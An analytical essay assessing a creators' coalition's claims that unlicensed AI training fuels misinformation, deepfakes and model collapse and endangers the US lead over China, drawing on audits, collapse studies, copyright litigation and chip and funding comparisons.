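The best argument that unlicensed training causes misinformation is that publishers respond to unpaid scraping by blocking AI companies' crawlers or moving articles behind a paywall, so models learn from whatever remains open. This argument does not appear in the launch release.

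The first part of this is happening. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training data, found that more than 28 percent of the most actively maintained sources in one widely used dataset had become fully restricted through robots.txt within about a year. A 2025 study by Nicolas Steinacker-Olsztyn, Devashish Gosain and Ha Dao found that 60 percent of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI company's crawler, compared with 9 percent of misinformation sites.

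It is less clear that this makes chatbots less accurate. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an audit in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, most often with the sources. But they could not trace these problems to gaps in the training data.

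NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, instead attributes a rise in chatbot misinformation to web search, which lets chatbots pick up falsehoods from unreliable sites while composing an answer. When its staff prompted ten chatbots about false claims in the news in August 2025, the chatbots repeated the claims 35 percent of the time, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero as developers connected them to web search. Developers have since replaced the models in both audits, so the percentages are out of date, but newer chatbots still rely on search.

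Licensing does little to keep propaganda out of training data, and a strict rule could make the problem worse. Propagandists want AI companies to copy their work and would give permission for free. If every use required consent, their sites would stay in the training data, while a newspaper that refused or asked too much would drop out. The coalition can reasonably answer that AI companies should then pay what good journalism costs, but the data would improve only if the companies chose to pay.

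Even a licensing deal may not improve an AI tool's answers. In March 2025 Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. The tools were wrong on more than 60 percent of 1,600 queries. ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, although the paper's owner, Hearst, had a content agreement with OpenAI. The test measured attribution rather than truth, but a reader who can't find the original article will struggle to check the claim.

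Researchers also haven't shown that the spread of AI text has made the web less accurate. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found no significant evidence that factual accuracy declined as AI text became more common. That result deserves limited weight. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, the team relied on a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to pick out the claims to check, and this part of the study is much shakier than the rest.

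Licensed models can mislead people too. In March 2024 Semafor reported that Adobe's Firefly had drawn Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, the same mistake that had embarrassed Google a few weeks earlier. The likely cause was a clumsy attempt to make the pictures diverse, which paying photographers would not have prevented.

### What a deepfake needs

Making a deepfake requires pictures or recordings of the target and a generator that can imitate them. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The political consultant behind the call had hired a magician to make the audio with a commercial voice-cloning tool. Such a tool learns during training how human voices vary, and the user then supplies a sample of the voice to be copied. Recordings of presidents and film stars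 are widely available.

Training data matters more when the user supplies only a written request. A model can draw a celebrity from a name alone if it was trained on enough captioned pictures of them. Getty Images, the photo agency, trained its image generator on its stock library but left out its news photographs, and its chief executive, Craig Peters, said in 2023 that the generator did not know who the Pope was. Leaving out those photographs was an effective safeguard. Licensing made it easier because Getty knew what was in its collection, but a generator trained on licensed news photographs as well could draw the Pope.

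Leaving famous faces out of the training data doesn't protect someone whose photograph a user uploads. In January 2026, the month the campaign began, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in ordinary photographs. After governments in several countries objected, Grok's developer, xAI, blocked it from editing real people into revealing clothing. xAI changed who could use the feature and for what, without needing to change the training data.

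The person shown or heard in a work often doesn't own its copyright. A photographer usually owns the copyright in a portrait, and a label often owns a singer's recordings, so an AI company can license both without asking the person whose face or voice they contain. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sold recordings to a buyer who, they say, told them the recordings were for research. They later recognised their voices in a product from the company Lovo. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their claim that the cloned voices infringed copyright, because copyright does not protect a voice as such. The judge allowed claims under New York's laws on consumer protection and the commercial use of a person's identity to proceed.

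### What a licence could change

The coalition has a better case if a licence also restricts how a work is used. It writes in the release that a licence defines the authorised uses of a work, "while other uses are not permitted". Two music deals from late 2025 show how such restrictions could limit slop. When Universal Music settled its lawsuit against Udio, Udio agreed to keep songs inside its own service and stopped letting users download them. Under Warner Music's deal with Suno, free users would lose the right to download songs, and paying users would get a monthly limit with the option to buy more.

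Those terms are a sensible way to reduce slop, because someone who wants to put 10,000 tracks on Deezer needs 10,000 files, and a limit on downloads makes each one harder or more expensive to get. The labels won the terms while suing both companies for infringement. A developer certain of winning on fair use would have had little reason to accept them, so the legal dispute over training can affect the amount of slop, at least by giving the labels bargaining power.

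The total number of AI tracks sent to Deezer shows no sign of an effect so far. Deezer was receiving about 60,000 a day in January 2026 and nearly 90,000 by October. These totals combine all generators, so they can't show whether the limits failed or producers moved to other tools. Producers can easily move, since anyone can download an open music model and make as many songs as they like on their own computer.

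Rights holders also negotiate for their own interests. A record label wants to stop AI-generated songs from competing with its catalogue, and the public also benefits from less musical slop. But the label has much less reason to demand that a chatbot get election dates right. A newspaper might demand accurate summaries of its own articles, but not of other publishers' articles.

Licensing fees could also help by paying for human work. A local paper that keeps two reporters because of a licensing deal can correct rumours that nobody else would check. This would be worthwhile even if the amount of slop stayed the same, but it depends on the owner spending the money on reporters.

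### The NO FAKES Act

To address deepfakes, the organisers already support the NO FAKES Act, which has little to do with training. It would create a federal right over digital copies of a person's voice and likeness. Under the version introduced in April 2025, people who publish unauthorised copies could be liable, as could companies whose products are designed primarily to make them. Online services would have to remove a copy after receiving a notice and keep the same file from reappearing. The bill includes exceptions for news, documentaries, satire and parody.

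SAG-AFTRA promoted the bill in a podcast with Moiya McTier, the coalition's adviser, and Mitch Glazier, the head of the RIAA. The bill would make an unauthorised copy of a singer's voice unlawful even if the generator's developer had licensed every recording it used. It therefore addresses deepfakes much more directly than licensing does.

Hogg and Garcia fear that NO FAKES would repeat the failures of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which lets copyright owners get material taken down by sending a notice. In 2007 Universal Music used the DMCA against a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. A federal appeals court later ruled that owners must consider fair use before sending such notices. Under NO FAKES, the complainant would not even need to own a copyright. A politician caught on camera could call an authentic recording a deepfake, and the service hosting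 it might remove it to be safe.

Hogg and Garcia also object that the bill turns a person's face and voice into something companies can acquire. A young actor might have to sign a ten-year licence to get a first job. They think older legal principles on privacy and impersonation already cover much of the harm, without creating a new kind of property to trade.

Replying on IPWatchdog, the Copyright Alliance calls the two DMCA examples, from 2007 and 2014, dated and cherry-picked. It argues that everyone needs protection, including parents who get a call from a cloned voice claiming their child is under arrest, and students whose classmates make fake nude pictures of them. It calls it "bizarre" that consumer advocates would want fewer people to have rights. This misses the second objection, since a right that people can be pressured into signing away may leave them worse off. But the Copyright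 Alliance is correct that Hogg and Garcia offer no worked-out alternative, only a request for "targeted solutions that protect everyone".

The worry about takedowns is more serious. A service could owe damages for leaving a deepfake online but risks little by removing a real video, so it has a reason to remove both. The bill would penalise people who knowingly send false notices, but the service would still have to decide quickly which notices to believe.

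Congress has already passed a narrower law, the Take It Down Act of 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It would help the students in the Copyright Alliance's example, but not the parents or a singer whose voice has been cloned.

The Copyright Alliance sees the campaign as about training rather than deepfakes. It has taken no formal position on the NO FAKES Act because the bill concerns interests other than copyright.

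## Could AI slop degrade future models and cost the US its lead?

In its launch release, which Allegro reprints, the coalition attributes the risk of model collapse to slop on the web and a shrinking supply of new human work. Researchers have proved that model collapse can happen and have produced it in experiments. But the severe form appears when each model trains only on the previous model's output, which is not how leading developers train. If AI text did make future models worse, it would affect Chinese models too, so the coalition would need a further premise to conclude that the US would lose its lead.

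### How model collapse works

Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of English, and someone trains a simple model that only copies the word frequencies in its sample. In a sample of 1,000 words, the word appears once on average, but there is a 37 percent chance that it doesn't appear at all. If it doesn't, the model will never produce it, and a second model trained only on the first one's output can't learn it either. Other rare words disappear permanently in later rounds, and common words make up more of the text.

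In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this loss of rare cases "early model collapse". In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less. The researchers attribute collapse mainly to the finite size of the samples. A model too simple for its data, like a curve with one peak fitted to data with two, can also contribute, as can errors introduced by the training procedure.

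The simplest case to calculate is a bell curve, such as the distribution of people's heights. Its variance measures how widely the values spread around the average. Each round draws M values at random from the current curve and fits a new bell curve to them. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It measures the spread around the sample's own average, which fits the sampled values better than the true average does, so it slightly underestimates the spread. On average, it gives (M − 1)/M of the true variance. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) rederives this standard result as the first step of its analysis.

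Each round therefore multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/M, and after n rounds (1 − 1/M)ⁿ of the original remains. With 100 values per round, each round removes 1 percent of the remaining variance, and 100 rounds leave about 37 percent of the original. The curve is then about 60 percent as wide as at the start. If the average height has not changed, people tall enough to be one in 740 at the start are now roughly one in three million.

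A statistician can correct the underestimate by dividing by M − 1 instead of M, which keeps the expected variance constant. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance in each run still shrinks to zero. This happens because the estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves the variance lower than it started. A few runs with very large variance keep the average up while the typical run narrows. With 100 values per round, the typical run loses nearly two thirds of its variance in 100 rounds.

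Collapse is much slower with more data. With a million values per round, 100 rounds of maximum-likelihood fitting remove only 0.01 percent of the expected variance. Suresh and his co-authors find that the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. By their formula, a word that occurred 1,000 times will almost certainly survive 100 rounds, while a word that occurred once has less than an even chance of surviving two. Since developers train on trillions of words, total collapse would take extremely long even under this harsh procedure, but a model could lose rare facts and expressions early.

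### Replacing human data or adding to it

Shumailov and his colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then split the articles into passages of 64 tokens, or pieces of text, and had the model continue each passage for another 64. They trained the next generation of the model on this artificial dataset, which was as large as the original, and repeated the process.

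The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when later generations were trained without any of the original articles. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

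The researchers generated the text with a method that searches for highly probable continuations. This discards unusual wording before the next model is trained, so the models probably lost variety faster than they would have with ordinary sampling.

A few months earlier, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) had questioned the assumption that each round's data disappears before the next, since nobody deletes the web after training a model. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. After each round they generated a new dataset of the same size, replacing the previous data with it in one version of the experiment and adding it to all the earlier data in the other.

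When new AI-generated stories replaced the old data, error on test stories rose from round to round. When the new stories were added to the old data, error stayed level or fell. The larger dataset does not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large but purely synthetic data still got worse, though more slowly. Because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, the experiment shows that models can avoid drifting away from their starting data, but it does not show that AI text is as good as human text.

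Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved the result for linear regression, a much simpler model. If each batch of synthetic data replaces the last, the expected error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the batches accumulate, the expected error after n rounds is the first model's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Rounds of training | Error when new data replaces old | Error when new data joins old |
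|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |
| No limit on rounds | Grows without limit | At most about 1.64 |

The hundredth batch makes up one hundredth of the accumulated data, so its random mistakes add one ten-thousandth as much squared error as those in the first batch. The error stays bounded even though the original data is by then 1 percent of the total.

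The results for images were less reassuring. The researchers trained another kind of model on 200,000 images of faces, and its error rose even when data accumulated, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but lost details such as glasses and accessories.

### What counts as collapse?

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. For *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some researchers count any increase in error as collapse, others only an error that grows without limit, and others the loss of rare data. One image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser's team cited the same graph as evidence that collapse had not occurred.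 Schaeffer worked on both the review and the Gerstgrasser study, so the review is not neutral on that dispute, but researchers do use the term inconsistently.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it performs significantly worse than it would have if trained on the same amount of natural data. Under this definition, a model could be better than every earlier model and still have collapsed. Most readers of the launch release would probably expect collapse to mean something more dramatic, such as chatbots that stop working.

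### How much human data is enough?

Turgeman and Tirer studied a situation closer to today's web, in which each round adds some new human data and some synthetic data, and the developer cannot tell them apart. For data that follow a bell curve, they proved that the estimates eventually converge on the true values if the human share stays fixed, however small, or shrinks towards zero slowly enough. But once more than half of each new batch is synthetic, the estimate of the average improves more slowly than it would with human data alone, and as the human share approaches zero, the improvement becomes arbitrarily slow. Graphite's estimate that about half of new English articles are AI-generated would put the web near that threshold, though nobody has shown that it applies to language models.

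Other theoretical results are more worrying. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This result and Turgeman and Tirer's can both be right because they make different assumptions about the synthetic data. Turgeman and Tirer assume that the model generating it improves as new human data arrives. If the synthetic data instead has a fixed flaw and always makes up the same share of the dataset, collecting more data doesn't remove the flaw. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) also concludes, from a geometric analysis, that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

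The best experimental evidence on mixtures comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), for which Meta researchers trained more than 1,000 language models on different combinations of web text and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. A model produces rephrased text by rewriting existing web pages, so the information in it still comes largely from people. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training only on model-generated, textbook-style material gave clearly worse results in many subject areas.

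These results are for synthetic data that researchers made to teach a model, which is very different from a page about eggs generated to attract advertising. The results disprove the idea that all AI text degrades a model, but they do not show that slop is harmless.

In 2024 Yunzhen Feng and colleagues trained models on synthetic solutions to matrix problems and on synthetic news summaries. The models got worse when the researchers used all the generated material, but selecting the better examples could prevent this, even with an imperfect selection method.

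### Why models have kept improving

Leading models continued to improve through 2026, while AI text spread to about a quarter of web pages by Visokay and colleagues' estimate. *Inside the AI Index* (2026), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, concluded that capabilities were advancing quickly. This improvement is strong evidence against a collapse in which each generation is worse than the last, but it doesn't show whether the models would have been even better with less AI text online.

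Developers filter web pages for quality and remove duplicates, which can limit the damage from slop and improves models even without a slop problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model that matched Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The institute credits careful selection of training data.

But filters do not reliably catch nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes tools that website owners use to trap AI crawlers in mazes of meaningless text. The researchers looked for pages from one such maze in FineWeb, a large public training dataset made from Common Crawl's web archive. Of 36 pages that Common Crawl had captured in two of its crawls, one was in FineWeb. It said that something "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and a language filter had rated it as English with 98.5 percent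 confidence. One bad page among more than 443 million documents does no harm, but the filtering methods the researchers reproduced could not separate the tools' defective pages from sound pages of the same kind. Fluent AI text is presumably even harder to filter out, especially since detectors can miss text from the newest models.

Older archives offer more dependable protection. Common Crawl has published copies of the public web since 2008, so developers can still train on pages from before ChatGPT. The experiments that show the most severe collapse assume this material is gone. But an archive from 2021 contains nothing about events in 2026, so developers still need some recent text.

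They have also come to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer, so a developer can generate millions of attempts and train the model only on the correct ones, which lets it learn from its own output without copying its mistakes. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of high-quality web text held back progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace.

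Most of this progress is in areas where someone can check whether an answer is right. A model can get much better at mathematics while its short stories become more alike, because no program can check whether a story is original. Schaeffer and colleagues, who think the fear of collapse is exaggerated, still expect models to lose some rare data and call the loss of diversity "a real issue". They warn that the harm often falls on small or disadvantaged groups, since there is less text by and about them. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) adds that training on the output of other companies' models can teach a model things its own data lacked, but can also make the models more alike.

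This gives some support to the coalition's warning of a "bland" future, but much less to its warning of a technological breakdown. The blandness may come from the way developers train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, rather than from slop in the training data. That training can make chatbots' writing more uniform whatever text they learned from.

### Will developers run out of human writing?

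The coalition's second worry, a shortage of new human work, has some basis. Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Will we run out of data?* estimated the stock of public human text good enough for training at about 300 trillion tokens, or roughly 240 trillion words. The 90 percent range was wide, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. The paper put the chance that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 at 80 percent.

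Such forecasts have been wrong before. In 2022 Epoch AI expected developers to run out of high-quality text by 2024. It later raised its estimate of the supply because carefully filtered web pages had proved at least as useful as books and scientific papers, and developers could train on the same text several times without much loss.

This shortage has little to do with artists' incomes. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 on 15 trillion the following year. No payment could make writers produce ten times as much in a year. In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI researcher willdepue likewise argues that the internet produces far too little good new text to meet developers' demand. He expects hard problems for reinforcement learning to run short as well.

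Professional writers also produce only a small part of the total. A 100,000-word novel is about 125,000 tokens, so a million new novels would add 125 billion tokens, or 0.04 percent of Epoch AI's estimated stock. Most web text comes from people who were not paid by the word or expected no payment, including forum users and hobbyists. Existing novels would remain even if every novelist stopped writing. The coalition is therefore wrong that future models could be left with only slop and synthetic data.

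"Stealing Isn't Innovation" would make a stronger argument if it focused on particular kinds of work. A report by a journalist who attended a trial may be the only record of what a witness said, and no archive or synthetic dataset can replace it. A model trained without new journalism could keep improving at mathematics while its coverage of recent events got worse. The same applies to specialised non-fiction and to writing in languages with few speakers. But this is an argument for supporting work that provides new information, and it applies to only some of the campaign's signatories.

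Scarcity could also make licences more attractive to developers. Epoch AI's estimate excludes non-public text, and a developer that has used most of the public web may be willing to pay for a publisher's private archive.

### Would worse data cost the United States its lead?

Even if slop made future models noticeably worse, the United States would stay ahead if American and Chinese models declined by the same amount. The coalition says slop threatens "America's AI superiority", but Chinese developers use much of the same web. Common Crawl and FineWeb are open to anyone. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* reports that Alibaba's team collected up to a trillion tokens of mathematical text for one of its Qwen models, partly from the web and partly from synthetic data.

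Slop would change the ranking only if it harmed American developers more than Chinese ones. That could happen if American companies relied more on recent web pages, or if Chinese companies had better filters or large stores of human writing that their rivals could not use. Any of these might be true, but the coalition offers no evidence for them.

A more plausible worry is that a shared limit would shrink the lead. If good human text ran out and nothing replaced it, the leading developers would probably reach the limit first, and those behind could catch up while the leaders stalled. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity skills, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so even a short stall could matter. But a stall would only bring the two countries level, and China would need some other advantage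 to move ahead.

A shortage of human text might also help the US, because developers with more chips would be better placed to make up for it. Generating and checking synthetic data takes a great deal of computing power, as does reinforcement learning. Stanford HAI reports that American models have generally used more computing power in training than Chinese ones, although the leading American companies no longer publish the figures.

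The argument about creators' incomes has the same gap. The coalition writes that for America to keep its lead, American creators "must be incentivized and rewarded". But a new American novel or news report that anyone can read online can also be used to train a Chinese model. Paying American creators would give American developers an advantage only if their Chinese competitors could not get the same work or could not use it as effectively.

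## Would requiring licences help China overtake the United States?

The coalition warns that unlicensed training puts America's lead in AI at risk. AI companies and the Trump administration argue instead that if American developers had to license what they train on, Chinese developers would keep copying for free and overtake them. A strict licensing rule could well slow American developers. But the United States owes its lead mainly to chips, money and researchers, and licensing would have to be very damaging to cancel those advantages.

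### What the companies asked for

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on a plan to keep the United States ahead in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model nearly as good as the best American ones. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, took R1 as a sign that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He wrote that if Chinese developers have "unfettered access to data" and American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

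Lehane calls the problem "copyright arbitrage". He argues that China can probably get all the data American companies can, and is unlikely to respect other countries' copyright. He concludes that a democracy that restricts training holds back its own developers and does little to protect its authors. He also objects to the European Union's opt-outs, which he says make the supply of data unpredictable, especially for small companies. He asked the government, among other things, to monitor copyright lawsuits and weigh in where "pro-innovation principles are at risk".

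Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asks for the same freedom to train as OpenAI, but its tone is calmer and its paragraph on copyright does not mention China. It argues that exceptions to copyright help scientists search the research literature and spare developers "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations". TheWrap's *Ben Stiller, Aubrey Plaza Among More Than 400 Stars Who Urge Trump* reported that Google had made a claim about China similar to OpenAI's, which obscures this difference between the two companies' arguments.

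Meta asked President Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Its warning about China concerned a different issue, export controls on models that anyone can download. Platformer observes that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek's success to justify policies they had wanted before most people had heard of DeepSeek. It says it is "absurd" to suggest that America would lose immediately if its companies had to license data.

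Trump made the argument on 23 July 2025, when he launched the finished plan. In remarks transcribed in IPI's *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*, he said an AI programme could not succeed if developers had to pay for every article or book. He called the idea "not doable" and added, "China's not doing it." He also said America was leading China "very substantially", a much safer lead than Lehane had seen four months earlier. The plan did not discuss whether training is fair use, an omission that Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* calls a "surprising snub" to the AI industry.

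### The Justice Department steps in

On 1 September 2026, about 18 months after Lehane's request, the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the OpenAI case before Judge Stein. A statement of interest gives the government's view in a lawsuit to which it is not a party, and it can be filed without the judge's permission. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reports that this appears to be the government's first intervention in the AI training cases, and that Stein does not have to follow the statement.

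The lawyers, who never name China, begin with national security. They cite a warning from Congress's auditors that failing to adopt AI could weaken the country's defences, and mention uses such as analysing intelligence and recommending targets for missile strikes. They argue that legal rules that make it much harder to build an AI industry "give a competitive advantage to foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered".

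They are also more cautious than OpenAI, which warned that the race would be "effectively over". In a footnote they take no position on whether licensing is feasible or would threaten the industry's survival. They claim only that licensing would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage to competitors in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property.

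Next, the lawyers appeal to scientific progress, citing an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in geometry and Anthropic's work on protein design. These are real achievements, but they do not try to show how much either achievement depended on newspapers or novels, the works at issue in the case.

They also fear that only the largest technology companies could pay licence fees, which would give those companies an "oligopoly", and that most of the money would go to "old mainstream media companies" because they own the most text. This concern is hard to reconcile with the national security argument. If the largest American companies, which are the ones ahead of China, can afford licences, they can go on training. The department could reply that the country also needs challengers, as DeepSeek was in China, but it does not make that argument.

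The lawyers argue that training is fair use because it is "exceedingly transformative". A newspaper publishes an article to inform its readers, they reason, whereas a developer copies it so that a model can learn patterns in language. Their main Supreme Court precedent is *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which Google had copied part of Oracle's Java code exactly. The Court found this to be fair use because it let programmers use their existing skills to write new software for smartphones.

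The lawyers also insist that training and output are separate uses. In their view, if ChatGPT reproduces an article, that raises a question about the output but not about the training. Sag, who agrees with most of the filing, thinks this is "a little bit too categorical". He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably writes close imitations of them. He argues that it would be very artificial to treat those imitations as irrelevant to the copying that made them possible.

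Finally, the lawyers reject the theory of market dilution, under which a flood of AI books could count as harm. They call Judge Chhabria's version "deeply flawed" and the Copyright Office's reasoning "threadbare". They argue that competition counts as harm only if it offers readers a substitute for the author's own protected expression, and that nobody owns a genre. Their example is the writer Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. They say that Chhabria's logic would have required her to pay Hemingway whenever she published. But Chhabria treated AI differently because it could flood the market for fiction, which Didion could not have done. The lawyers have a better point when they say that a "wholesale rewriting" of copyright for a new technology is a job for elected representatives.

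*U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) calls the intervention "highly unusual". *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that it also surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, both of which declined to comment. If so, the department did not coordinate its position with the two agencies that know the subject best. The legal reasoning may still be sound, but Stein has less reason to treat that position as the considered view of the whole government.

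Publishers attacked the filing at once. *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a *Times* spokesperson accused the administration of siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the creators whose work they stole. Vivek Shah, the head of Ziff Davis, a publisher that is also suing OpenAI, called the argument muddled because the department complains about the burden of licensing but takes no position on whether licensing could work. The department's two positions are compatible, since licensing could be both workable and expensive. But its argument about foreign adversaries depends on how large a disadvantage licensing would create, and the department cannot say that without a view on how hard licensing would be.

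### The argument in four premises

The companies and the administration rely on roughly the same argument:

1. Chinese developers will train on copyrighted work without permission, whatever American law requires.
2. A duty to license would leave American developers with much less data, or make the data much more expensive.
3. The loss would be large enough to cost the United States its lead.
4. Keeping the lead is a good enough reason to let companies train without paying.

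Whether the second premise is true depends on what deals developers could make and how many works the licence requirement would cover. Even if it is true, the argument fails unless the third premise is also true.

### What China requires of its developers

As written, Chinese law gives AI developers less freedom to copy than American law does. China's Copyright Law has no general fair use rule. It lists permitted uses, such as private study and small-scale copying for scientific research, and none clearly covers commercial AI training. Since August 2023, government rules on generative AI have also required companies to use training data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. These rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

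Chinese courts have so far been stricter about what AI models produce than about what they are trained on. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable because its image service produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court ordered the company to prevent such pictures and to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data, because someone else had trained the model.

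Later that year a court in Hangzhou ordered a platform to pay 30,000 yuan for helping its users infringe copyright. The users had shared small add-on models that produced Ultraman pictures. But the judges suggested that courts should be more tolerant of training itself, provided the developer does not aim to reproduce the original expression. An appeals court upheld the decision. Chinese judges who follow this approach will reach decisions similar to the two California rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta.

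Chinese developers do not have "unfettered access to data", since they also face a restriction that American ones do not. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, they are supposed to reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful, including political material that the Communist Party censors.

In practice, though, the first premise is largely right. Damages of a few thousand dollars will not deter a large company, and an American novelist would struggle to discover that a Chinese developer had copied her book, let alone prove it in a Chinese court. Right holders have a better chance against Chinese companies that do business in the United States. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the Chinese developer MiniMax in California over a video service that could generate their characters.

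### Why American models are ahead

Chinese models are months behind the best American ones. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Its October 2026 figure for cybersecurity skills alone is close to that average. Such estimates depend on which tests researchers choose, and they exclude unreleased models.

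By Lehane's own account, China "already likely has access to all the same data", and American models are still ahead, so access to data cannot explain this gap. He gives a better explanation in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, where he says America is winning on talent and chips, while China has moved quickly on energy and has collected a great deal of data from its citizens.

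Chips are probably the most important difference. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power it could identify and China had 15 percent, although the survey covered only a fraction of the world's machines. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In January 2026 Justin Lin, then in charge of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had a less than 20 percent chance of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. One reason he gave was that American companies could devote far more computing power to research.

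Trump has done less to protect this advantage than to protect free access to data. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. He may have had good commercial reasons, but an administration that wanted above all to keep China behind would give restricting chip sales priority over avoiding royalties.

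The United States also has an advantage in funding. Stanford's AI Index put private American investment in AI at $109 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times China's, although this comparison omits much of the Chinese state's spending. Licence fees would have to be enormous to matter at this scale. OpenAI (2025) told the White House in October that it and its partners had planned more than $400 billion of data-centre investment over the next three years. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors is less than 0.5% of that sum, though it settled claims over past piracy and did not buy a licence for future training.

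The American lead in talent depends heavily on immigration. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth, 42 percent worked in the United States, but only 18 percent had earned their first degree there, and 47 percent had earned it in China. Google asked the government to make it easier to recruit such people. A change in visa policy could affect American competition with China more than a change in copyright.

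The main American weakness is electricity supply. Google called a shortage of new energy "the core constraint" on building AI infrastructure in the near term. OpenAI warned in its October submission that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51.

#### How much would licensing have to cost?

Even if all this is true, data could still matter, because a developer that lost half its text would build a worse model with the same chips. The useful question is how much American progress would have to slow before China caught up.

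Suppose the lead is seven months, China keeps its present pace, and licensing makes American developers 10 percent slower. In a year they would make 10.8 months' worth of progress instead of 12. The lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year and last almost six years. If licensing halved their speed, the lead would disappear in 14 months. Lehane's prediction depends on a slowdown of roughly that size, but he doesn't estimate how much licensing would slow developers.

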